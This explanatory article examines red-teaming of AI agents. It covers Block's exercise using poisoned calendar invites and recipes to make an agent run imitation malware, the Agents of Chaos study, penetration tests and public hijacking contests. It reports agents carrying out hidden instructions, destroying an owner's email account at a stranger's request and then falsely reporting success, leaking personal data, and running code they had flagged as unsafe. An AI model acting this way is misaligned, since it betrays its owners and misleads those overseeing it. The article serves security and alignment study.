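# Testing the alignment of deployed AI agents through adversarial security exercises

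## What an attack on an AI agent can test

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Red teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Companies, governments and researchers red-team AI agents, under rules agreed beforehand, to see whether an outsider can make them do harm or whether they do it unprompted. These exercises are of interest partly because they might reveal something about a model's alignment, which is how reliably it pursues the goals and keeps to the limits that its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks.

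An attack on an AI agent tests the whole deployment, which is a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, guardrails and users. Guardrails are protections around the model, such as a filter on incoming text, a classifier that inspects each action before it happens, or a permission rule. They are separate from the model's own dispositions, and a firm can add or remove them without changing the model. The results of an exercise are hard to interpret because any part of the deployment may be the reason it did or did not end in harm.

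### One log entry, three explanations

Suppose a firm gives its staff an email assistant that can read the inbox, search the shared folders and send messages. The firm has instructed the assistant to keep confidential files inside the firm. A security officer then discovers from the log that the assistant emailed a confidential file to a stranger.

Perhaps someone outside the firm had sent an email with a hidden instruction, and the model carried it out while summarizing the inbox for an employee. Or perhaps there was no attacker, and an employee asked the model to send the file to the project team after an administrator had mistakenly added an outside address to the team's permission list. Or perhaps there was neither an attack nor a wrong setting. An employee asked for help speeding up a slow negotiation, and the model sent the other side the firm's confidential terms because that would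 get the contract signed sooner.

The same log line supports a different conclusion in each case. The hidden instruction shows that an outsider can hijack the assistant. The faulty permission list shows that an administrator made a mistake. The firm learns almost nothing about the model from it, since a perfectly aligned model or a careful human secretary would also have sent the file. The negotiation most clearly concerns alignment, because the model had the limit in its instructions and crossed it without anyone pushing it to.

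A single leak may be evidence about whether an outsider can make the agent do harm, whether the guardrails stop the harm, or whether the model would do harm with no outsider involved.

A log that shows no breach is just as ambiguous, and this ambiguity is easier to overlook. If a red team plants a hidden instruction and no file leaves the firm, the model may have ignored the instruction. It may also have tried to obey and been blocked by a filter, in which case the deployment's safeguards worked even though the model failed the test. Or the model may never have opened the message, or the attack may have been weak.

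To tell these apart, an investigator needs the log line, everything the model read before it acted, the permission settings at that moment, and the ability to rerun the episode with one thing changed. If the leak disappears when the investigator removes the hidden instruction and reruns the episode, the instruction was a cause. The investigator can test the permission settings the same way, by correcting them and rerunning the episode. If the leak persists with a clean inbox and correct settings, the remaining explanation is the model's propensity, meaning how often it misbehaves with no attacker steering it. A language model can act differently on the same input, so the investigator has to run each version many times. Propensity is still hard to measure, because the behaviour may be rare and because the model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), whether or not it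 says so, and behave differently as a result.

The causes can also combine. A hijacking normally needs two failures, a model that follows the hidden instruction and guardrails that let the resulting action through:

share of attacks that do harm = share the model follows × share of those that the guardrails miss

If an assistant's model follows 40 per cent of hidden instructions and a classifier on outgoing mail catches 95 per cent of the resulting leaks, 2 per cent of attacks succeed. The same share succeed against an assistant that has no classifier but whose model follows only 2 per cent of hidden instructions. A test of the whole product gives both assistants the same score, though the first model follows hidden instructions twenty times as often. The difference becomes apparent when somebody uses the first model in a new product without the classifier.

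Testers can separate the two factors by attacking the model with its guardrails switched off. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, calls for signatories to give evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse. Removing safety training changes the model's dispositions rather than exposing them as removing a filter would. An attack on a helpful-only model can therefore show what the model is able to do, but not how the released version is inclined to behave.

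### Attacks and how testers count them

The hidden instruction in the stranger's email is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it serves the attacker instead of the user. A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or told it to refuse, as when an employee with a grudge talks the assistant into mailing the file out. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, instead uses "prompt injection" for both. It calls an attack direct when it arrives through the chat and indirect when it sits in outside data.

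Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If twenty attackers each send the email assistant fifty messages and each gets the file once, the rate is 2 per cent when counted by message and 100 per cent when counted by attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides successful interactions by the number of user sessions, which is a reasonable choice, but its rate can be compared directly only with rates that use the same denominator.

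Who is attacking, and how persistently, also matters. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. It is easy to repeat, but a developer who knows the set can prepare for it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack in response to the target's defenses, as a real attacker would. An attack transfers if it was found on one model or task and also works on another. Transfer matters to a firm whose assistant has never faced a red team, because someone may already have found an attack elsewhere that works on it.

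### Whether resistance to hijacking is part of alignment

Whether the hijacked assistant is misaligned depends on how broadly one defines the term, and both the broad and narrow definitions have some merit.

On the broad usage, an aligned agent is one that keeps serving its user. The employee asked for a summary, and the assistant did a stranger's bidding. It is little comfort to the employee that the model had no prior inclination to leak anything. The fault also lies at least partly in the model. An email in the inbox is information about what its sender wants, and a model that treats it as an order has mixed up whose instructions count, which is the sort of thing developers can train for. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, borrows the vocabulary of alignment for this purpose and sorts inputs into aligned, misaligned and non-instruction. (There the word describes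 the input and no longer the model, which gives some idea of how far the broad usage can stretch.)

On the narrow usage, alignment concerns the model's own goals, and the hijacked assistant looks more like a clerk who was fooled by a forged invoice than a disloyal one. The clerk's employer may want to train him better and require a second signature. The European Commission's code makes roughly this distinction. It lists "misalignment with human intent" among a model's propensities, along with others such as power-seeking and colluding with other AI systems. The entry closest to hijacking an agent, though not quite the same, is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which is in a separate list with access to tools and the level of human oversight.

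The best reason for keeping the narrow usage available is that a model can have either property without the other. A model might have no tendency to leak files and still obey every forged instruction. A model that pursued its own goals could be hard to hijack, because following a stranger's instructions would distract it from those goals. It would do well on a prompt injection test, but that result would provide very little reassurance about its goals.

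The definition of alignment given at the start includes "how reliably", so it leans towards the broad usage, in which resistance to hijacking is one component of alignment. A successful hijacking is evidence that the assistant does not reliably serve its user, but it does not show what the model would do with a clean inbox. Jailbreaks show why the definition has to mention developers as well. An assistant that leaks the file because its own user asked is serving that user but breaking the limit that the firm and the developer set.

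### From war games to language models

Red teaming developed as a way to study threats from outsiders, and that is still its emphasis. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice to computing in the 1980s, when its red teams tested the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to do similar work.

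These teams all imagined an opponent, and security teams still describe the job that way. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, writes that their core mission has always been to prepare organisations for real-world attackers. For that purpose, a leak counts as a failure whatever its cause. A security team wants to know the cause so that it can choose a repair, and if a better mail filter stops the theft, the team has done its job whether or not the model would still have handed over the file.

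Language models were a different kind of target. In 2022, DeepMind used one language model to generate test prompts for another in a laboratory study. In another that year, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to draw harmful text out of its models, then released a dataset of 38,961 of their attacks. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. The laboratory studies mostly tested what a model would say, whereas an attack on an agent tests what it will do, so the permissions and filters around the agent matter more.

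Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the larger system of software, users and institutions in which a model works. In the email example, a team that attacked only the model would never find the faulty permission list. Some practitioners already test more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, describes the core of the practice as imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems. This approach suits a firm that wants to protect its files, but it makes alignment harder to study, because the more faithfully a test reproduces the whole product, the harder it is to tell which part caused the result. A team that wants to learn about both security and alignment has to test the whole product and then test its parts separately.

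### The "security theater" objection

A more damaging criticism is that much AI red teaming reassures people without establishing anything. Governments had begun to rely on the practice when Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*; the 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. The researchers examined six exercises from public reports, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON event, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what exactly the team should attack or what should follow from the findings. They argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", or protection for show.

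Their case studies partly support the criticism. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and only three published specific examples of what the testers had found. Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task and in some cases kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Incentives were also a problem. An internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, while an external team that might recommend it often lacks the power to block the release.

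The point about releases is weaker than it first looks, because a red team can be useful without stopping a release if the developer repairs the flaws it finds. However, Feffer and colleagues report that companies often gave no specifics of their repairs and followed no standard for reporting improvements, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs had worked. The paper covers six cases from early 2024 and before, all known only through what organisations chose to disclose, so it cannot establish how the whole industry behaves and does not claim to. It criticises inflated claims about red teaming but does not reject the practice, and it reports that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

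The complaint about vague purposes applies especially to agents. Feffer and colleagues want testers to settle several questions before they begin, including which version of the model they are attacking, what guardrails are already in place, which threat they are probing and what would count as success. If a team attacking the email assistant doesn't say whether it is testing the model or the mail filter, it can truthfully report that "no confidential files leaked", and readers will draw whichever conclusion they hoped for.

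Some of this testing is now a legal duty in the European Union. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that amendments of July 2026 left it in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The article requires the model's provider to test the model. It does not cover a firm that only connects another company's model to its staff's inboxes, although that firm controls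 the permission list.

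## Live exercises against working agents

A firm that connects other companies' models to its own systems can red-team the result even if the law doesn't require it. The payments company Block did this with goose, an open-source agent it built for coding, debugging and automating office work. The agent reaches outside services through extensions and can run commands on its user's computer. Block's staff choose the model behind it from a long list offered by many vendors, so Block did not make the most important part of the deployment it red-teamed.

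### Operation Pale Fire

Block's offensive security team named the exercise Operation Pale Fire and played the outside attackers. According to Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, the team wanted to know how attackers could use goose to compromise employees. The team prepared a program that imitated common data-stealing malware and tried to get goose to run it on somebody's laptop. The exercise was public by 14 January 2026, when Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) relayed part of an interview with Block's security chief.

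The first campaign used calendar invitations. An outsider could place an event on an employee's work calendar containing an instruction the employee would not see. When the employee asked about the day's meetings, goose would read the instruction. The team sent about 50 invitations a day, the most that Google's limits allowed, and had no successes after roughly five days.

None of the roughly 250 invitations succeeded, but Block credits the models with only part of that result. Staff were running goose on many different models, and an attack the team had tuned on one model might fail on another, even one from the same vendor. (Public competitions have measured how often attacks transfer between models.) A model can also respond differently to the same text on different occasions. The model read each invitation alongside the employee's other calendar entries and enabled tools, which varied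 from person to person. Partway through the exercise, the calendar extension received a full update, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and missed the planted event.

The update makes it harder to treat the zero as evidence of alignment. For part of that week, a bug in the calendar tool was protecting Block's staff, and fixing the bug would have removed that protection.

There is also a problem with the denominator. An invitation tests the model only if the employee asks goose about the calendar and the extension then hands the event over, which adds two factors to the earlier equation:

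share of invitations that do harm = share of recipients who ask goose × share of those requests in which the tool delivers the event × share the model follows × share of those that the guardrails miss

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. The team detected successes by watching for requests to its own server, so when none came, it could not tell which factor was responsible. Suppose ten employees asked about their day and the extension delivered the event to three of them. The models would then have resisted only three attacks, a much weaker record than resisting 250.

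The models' own dispositions made the attack harder to prepare. Block's attackers found that current models had "greatly improved task alignment", which forced them to write a long injection where a short one might once have worked. The length made the text conspicuous, so they also had to hide it. The evidence for this effect comes from the attackers' experience while preparing the campaign, not from measurement.

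For the second campaign, the team wanted a route that depended less on the model and the tools, so it chose goose's "recipes", shared workflow files that bundle a prompt with settings and extensions. goose added a recipe's text to the model's standing instructions, where it had far more influence than text from a calendar, and the interface did little to show users what a recipe contained. The team invited staff to what looked like an internal training session and walked them through running a poisoned recipe. This time requests reached the team's server, but the program never ran because the hidden instruction had a typo. Someone who later read in the log that no laptops were compromised might have wrongly credited the model or a filter.

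In the third campaign, the team contacted goose's developers directly through public channels and pretended to report a bug in the recipe system. An employee ran the recipe while investigating the report, and the imitation malware ran on the employee's laptop.

Block's monitoring soon flagged the unusual behaviour. The detection and response team isolated the affected environment, then worked with the attackers to trace how the prompt had led to the activity on the laptop. The existing controls had caught the attack after it succeeded, but Block concluded that it needed a better view of what agents do on the machines that host them.

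Block has since changed its calendars to show an outside invitation only if the user knows the sender, has dealt with them before, or has acknowledged the invitation. goose now displays a recipe's instructions when a user loads it, and it removes the invisible characters that had concealed the attack. The developers added a first version of a prompt injection detector, and the security team revised its monitoring and its incident response procedures.

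### How much of the breach was the model's doing

The successful attack is weaker evidence against the model than a success in the first campaign would have been. A model that obeys a stranger's calendar entry makes the same mistake as the email assistant that obeyed a stranger's email. But the people who run an agent use standing instructions to tell it what to do, and developers train models to give those instructions priority. Goose copied a stranger's recipe into the standing instructions without showing it to the user, so the model could hardly be expected to know that the recipe wasn't a legitimate instruction.

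That does not clear the model entirely. The hidden instruction led it to fetch and run an unfamiliar program, which is a strange step in debugging a display problem, and a more careful model might have checked with the user first. Block does not say which model the employee was using or whether another would have run the program. To measure the model's share of the blame, the team would have had to run the same recipe on each model available to staff, both with the instruction hidden and with it in plain view.

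The employee's share of the responsibility seems small to moderate. Running a stranger's file is risky, but open-source maintainers regularly get bug reports from strangers, and reproducing the bugs is part of the job. Because the text was concealed, this employee also couldn't see the most obvious warning sign.

Block concludes that no single control would have prevented the attack, but one of its own fixes, showing the hidden text on the recipe screen, might have. A developer checking that file for faults would have had a decent chance of noticing the text. It is harder to say whether a busy employee at the sham training session would have read it.

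All the changes Block lists are outside the model. Block doesn't train the models and had few other options, so the list shows what the company could change more than where the fault lay.

### Agents of Chaos

Pale Fire's attackers had one goal and measured everything against it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended exercise, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to find out what could go wrong with six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a memory that lasts between conversations. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted command-line access. It could also rewrite its own operating instructions.

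Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an "owner" who configured and controlled it. Most of the attacks came from "non-owners", who could talk to an agent but had no authority over it.

One failure began when Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but she kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account on the machine, asked her to confirm, and did it. Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. But the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

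The missing tool was a fault in the setup, and the episode might have ended harmlessly if Ash had had it. Ash's other errors are harder to attribute to the software. Ash accepted a stranger's approval to destroy something that belonged to its owner, then falsely reported what the destruction had achieved. Shapira and colleagues found the same mismatch between reports and results in other cases. This matters for oversight because an owner who reads only the agent's reports would believe the job was done.

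In the second failure, the researchers invented an owner for Jarvis and planted emails containing his Social Security number, bank details and medical information. When a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, Jarvis refused. When the same person asked for the email that contained it, Jarvis provided the full text, unredacted. Jarvis evidently had some disposition to protect the number, but it depended on how the request was phrased and did not extend to checking what it was about to send. A filter that looked for such numbers in outgoing text would have stopped the leak without changing that disposition.

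In the third, an attacker took over Ash by impersonating its owner. He first adopted the owner's display name in a channel where he had already been talking to Ash, but Ash noticed that the attacker's user ID had not changed. When he tried again in a new private channel, Ash had no record of those earlier exchanges and accepted the name as proof. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, took a new name and reassigned administrative access. The agent and model were the same in both channels, and the main difference was what Ash could see. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. This would partly fix the problem on Discord, but a fix could be much harder on platforms with no such ID.

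The agents also behaved well in ways the researchers had not expected. One researcher tried to get Ash to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, using disguised text, instructions inside an image and fake claims of authority. Ash decoded the disguised message, identified its purpose and refused. It kept refusing through more than fourteen variations on the fake authority claims.

The other safe case involves the two Claude agents. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded both to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it looked like social engineering. Mira agreed and announced that it would stop complying. Nobody had told them to discuss suspicious requests. The researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's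 memory files, so it is unclear whether Mira would have followed it the next time.

This case also shows why it is risky to attribute an agent's behaviour to its model. Doug and Mira had the same model, the same owner and essentially the same request, but they responded in opposite ways. The difference could have come from their different histories and settings or from chance, and one trial each is not enough to tell which.

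For the same reason, the study cannot rank Kimi K2.5 against Claude Opus 4.6. All three failures above involve Kimi agents, but the Claude agents, Doug and Mira, failed as well. They carried out most of the file and command-line tasks that non-owners gave them, and both let a non-owner fill up storage on the owner's server. Ash appears in eight of the cases, probably largely because people attacked it so often. A fair comparison would repeat the same attacks on agents that differ only in their model.

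### Counting the cases

The published totals differ because the researchers sorted the sixteen cases in more than one way. Shapira and colleagues present the first eleven as their case studies and the remaining five as failed attempts, meaning that the attacker failed. In their conclusion they refer to ten substantial vulnerabilities. The project's website, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours.

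The difference is case nine, in which Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. It is among the eleven case studies but is not a vulnerability, and the website moves it to the safe column. Eleven plus five and ten plus six are the same sixteen cases. (Calling a successful download a safety behaviour is generous. It was good teamwork, and nobody was attacking.)

The ten vulnerabilities are also a mixed group. In one, the service behind Kimi K2.5 cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects with an unexplained error, which is a problem for users but involves no hijacking. In another, tested after the two weeks had ended, Ash sent a false and defamatory alarm to its email contacts on the orders of someone posing as its owner. The count is a reasonable description of what the researchers found, but it would be a poor score to compare with another study's.

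### Why there is no failure rate

Shapira and colleagues say that they set out to establish that critical vulnerabilities existed, not to estimate how often they occur, so ten out of sixteen should not be read as a failure rate of 62.5 per cent. One example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. A single disclosure refutes the claim that an agent with Jarvis's setup will not disclose its owner's Social Security number to a stranger, however many times the agent had refused before.

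The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so their results cannot give a success rate. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The published case would look the same whether that success was one of five attempts (20 per cent) or one of a hundred (1 per cent). The attempts were also not independent, because people changed their approach after each refusal and the agents carried memories and altered instructions from one conversation to the next.

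Ash's fourteen refusals are weak evidence that attacks would rarely succeed. Even if they had been independent trials drawn from one fixed pool of attacks, fourteen refusals would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true attack success rate as high as about 19 per cent, since 0.81 to the fourteenth power is roughly 0.05. The attacks were also variations on one theme, so the refusals provide even less evidence about other kinds of attack.

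Ash's refusals of the fake authority claims are little evidence that it would resist an adaptive attack. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a set of rules in an online document that he could edit afterwards, and he later slipped harmful instructions into it. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using what Ash had said in refusing, and Ash eventually complied every time.

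Critics can fairly object to the study's setup. According to OpenClaw's own security guidance, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to their chat channels. The researchers ignored this advice, put no restrictions on the agents' tools and, as they acknowledge, ended up with a "homebrewed" system. A defender of OpenClaw could argue that the researchers left out safeguards and then reported the failures that this made possible.

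The objection applies most strongly to the impersonation attack, which depended on a stranger being able to open a private channel with Ash. It applies less strongly to the Jarvis case, because an assistant that manages an inbox will receive email from strangers however carefully its owner restricts the chat, and a model that gives a whole message to anyone who asks for it is a liability there too. People also expose their agents to outside content. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. The study gives no way to estimate how many of those also had an unrestricted command line.

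Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from deeper ones. They place prompt injection in the deeper group because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. They call it "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". It is plausible that this makes resistance to prompt injection impossible to guarantee, but it doesn't settle how often an attack will work. Ash's refusals show that a model with this weakness can still resist many attacks.

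The study's most interesting suggestion about alignment is that agents tend to serve whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. In one case, Ash had named six people in a public post without their consent, and a researcher used this mistake to shame it into one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. If so, the weakness comes from dispositions that developers instilled on purpose. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing models with and without that training.

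The exercise shows much less about what the agents would do with nobody steering them. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features for working on their own. They tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The post that named six people is among the few harms in the study that did not begin with an attacker, and it looks more like carelessness about privacy than pursuing some other goal.

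### Flaws in ordinary software

Some breaches of AI systems exploit ordinary software flaws and so give no evidence about the model's alignment. In early 2026 the security firm CodeWall broke into Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform for research and strategy work. Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reported CodeWall's claim that its AI agent had gained full access to the production database within two hours, including 46.5 million chat messages and a list of 728,000 sensitive file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk". McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said that the company had fixed it within hours. It added that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher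 or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The flaw was SQL injection, in which a database executes part of an outsider's input as a command. Programmers have known about it since the 1990s, as The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* pointed out. The breach could still have affected the model's behaviour, because Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database and an intruder with write access could have changed them, though this remained only a possibility. The Decoder also cites a security analyst, Edward Kiledjian, who thinks that CodeWall overstated what it had demonstrated.

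Penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, have found similar problems in products whose model was also under attack. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agents. One agent was an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes code changes. An outsider could hide instructions in a bug report, wait for the project's owner to assign it to the assistant, and from there reach the servers that hosted the assistant. The developers had assumed that anyone who assigned a report to the assistant was consenting to whatever it then did. But the owner saw a formatted page that left out the hidden instructions, while the assistant read them in the raw text.

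The other product was a platform for building agents. The testers could bypass the model through a debugging feature that let users run their own code on the company's servers, so aligning the model better would not have helped. The testers also asked the model for code that would give them control of the machine. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway. This is probably the most direct evidence in the two tests about a model's dispositions. It suggests that recognising a danger and holding back are separate abilities, though one episode on a platform designed for experimenting with code can't show how often a model recognises a danger and proceeds anyway.

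In both products, weak isolation around the agent made the damage worse. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many weaknesses in agents are of kinds that security engineers have seen for decades. Two tests by one team are weak evidence about the whole industry, but they give reason to doubt that a company's private code and formal reviews will have dealt with these problems.

### What Microsoft's red team learned

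Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots. About three quarters of the targets were therefore systems built around a model.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025, warns that an attack that works on a bare model may not work on a product that contains the model. The weakness can also lie outside the model. One AI application for processing video was vulnerable because of an outdated component for handling video files. Its developers fixed the problem by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

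The team also found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as or better than mathematically optimised ones. Optimised attacks usually require full access to the model's internals, which people outside the company rarely have for a commercial product. This finding is a reason to take the Agents of Chaos results seriously, even though the researchers there relied mostly on conversation.

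A model that follows instructions better is not automatically better aligned. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which the team notes may also make a model easier to jailbreak. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to its users, and possibly to attackers too.

Microsoft's team distinguishes benchmarking, which compares many models on the same questions, from red teaming, which looks for kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet. The hundred products gave the team experience with a wide range of systems, but it publishes no success rates for them, and most of the work predates the current generation of agents.

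The team does not expect the work ever to be finished. It cites theoretical and experimental results indicating that some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any output a model has a non-zero chance of producing. Training can make such an output rarer but does not rule it out. On this view, a realistic aim is to make attacks not worth the effort and expense. The team hopes that prompt injection will be largely contained by layered defences, as the buffer overflow has been, a software flaw that was a constant threat in the early 2000s.

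That comparison is more optimistic than the one Shapira and colleagues' argument suggests, and the Lilli breach helps show why. SQL injection also exploits a confusion between data and commands, but programmers know how to keep the two apart in a database, and Lilli's developers had failed to do it everywhere. Nobody has an equally dependable method for a language model. Layered defences may still make prompt injection rare and difficult, as Microsoft's team hopes, but they would have to do so without that clean separation.

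In June 2026, after twelve months of attacking agents, Microsoft updated its list of the ways they fail. Microsoft (2026) reports that the year's findings confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, and it adds seven new failure modes. One is the compromise of the plugins, tool connections and prompt templates that agents take from outside suppliers. Block's poisoned recipe would fit this category fairly well. Microsoft also found that agents that operate a computer through its screen needed their own category, because tricks once aimed at human users now work on the model.

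The same year of testing showed that approval prompts alone do not protect an agent, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Red Team Warns Agentic AI Systems Can Bypass Human Approval Controls*. The developer at Block and the project owner in IBM's test each in effect approved an action by starting the agent, but neither could see the instruction it was about to follow.

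## Public competitions to hijack agents

Shapira and colleagues could not give a failure rate for their agents because they had not recorded every unsuccessful attack. The organisers of a public competition can calculate this rate because they run the agents on their own platform, pay strangers to attack them and log every message, so they know how many attempts people made and how many succeeded.

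Most of the published figures come from the Arena, a platform that the security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. In its first contest, 631 participants competed for $40,000 by trying to get 25 chatbot models to produce harmful text (Gray Swan, 2024). In two later contests, with results published in 2025 and March 2026, entrants attacked agents.

### How a competition works

The organisers write a set of scenarios. Each gives an agent a job, some tools and usually some written rules, and names one forbidden behaviour that the entrant tries to cause. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the 2025 contest, in which one agent was a medical clerk with access to a hundred patients' records. The entrant had to make it disclose another patient's records. Another agent sold medicines under a rule that capped insulin at $35 a vial, and entrants had to make it sell at least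 1,250 vials at $350 or more. The tools were simulated, and sales were only recorded in a log.

Entrants know a good deal about the target. In the contest published in 2026, they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to cause and could see which tools the agent had already used. Block's attackers knew much less, because they could not see the rest of an employee's calendar or tell which model would read their invitations.

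The platform hides the model's name. Under the rules of Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, another Arena event, entrants who try to identify a model risk disqualification. They must also send every message by hand and keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event. A criminal could automate the messages and buy attacks from other people.

Software does most of the judging. If the forbidden behaviour is an action, a program checks whether the agent called the right tool with the right details. For forbidden text, the 2025 organisers had three language models vote. Entrants could appeal if their attempt was ruled a failure, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Because entrants had no reason to appeal a success, appeals could only raise the number of successful attacks recorded.

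Some of the wins were false. One scenario forbade the agent to write French, and an entrant won by having it repeat a word common to both French and English a hundred times. Another entrant persuaded the sales agent that the insulin was ten times the usual strength, which made ten times the price look fair. Misjudging the second case matters more for alignment, because the scenario required the agent to overcharge knowingly, and the judges recorded greed when the agent was honest and had been deceived.

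### Three per cent of attempts, nearly every agent

The 2025 contest ran from 8 March to 6 April, with 44 scenarios and 22 models from eight developers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Entrants got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour at least once.

The paper also reports that nearly all agents broke their rules on most behaviours within 10 to 100 queries, a much more alarming figure. Both figures are correct but describe different attackers.

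Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 30 per cent, and in the paper the attack success rate for most models was already close to 100 per cent at ten queries.

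The figure of 10 to 100 queries also reflects selection, because it comes from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the organisers built from attacks that had already worked. They filtered the contest's successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour. That left 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models. With a single query, the attacks succeeded on between 20 and 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. If each query had a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent queries would succeed about 89 per cent of the time.

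The stock averages roughly 107 attacks per behaviour, so a hundred queries are enough to try nearly all the attacks for one behaviour. If the model had been in the contest, those queries would include attacks that had already beaten it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stock also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

The 3.4 per cent figure covers all contest entrants, including beginners, and counts everyone's failed first drafts. The benchmark represents an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, so it is probably more relevant to a company worried about professional criminals.

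The paper also found that indirect attacks, planted in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks in the chat. Both rates come from a count with an overall average of 12.7 per cent, so they are not comparable with the 3.4 per cent figure.

These results come from models of spring 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, and developers have since made their models harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models do too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to be informative. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026 against 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's summary does not specify whether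 the models were working as agents, so these figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that the gap between the strongest and weakest models is still very wide.

### Hijacks that the user doesn't see

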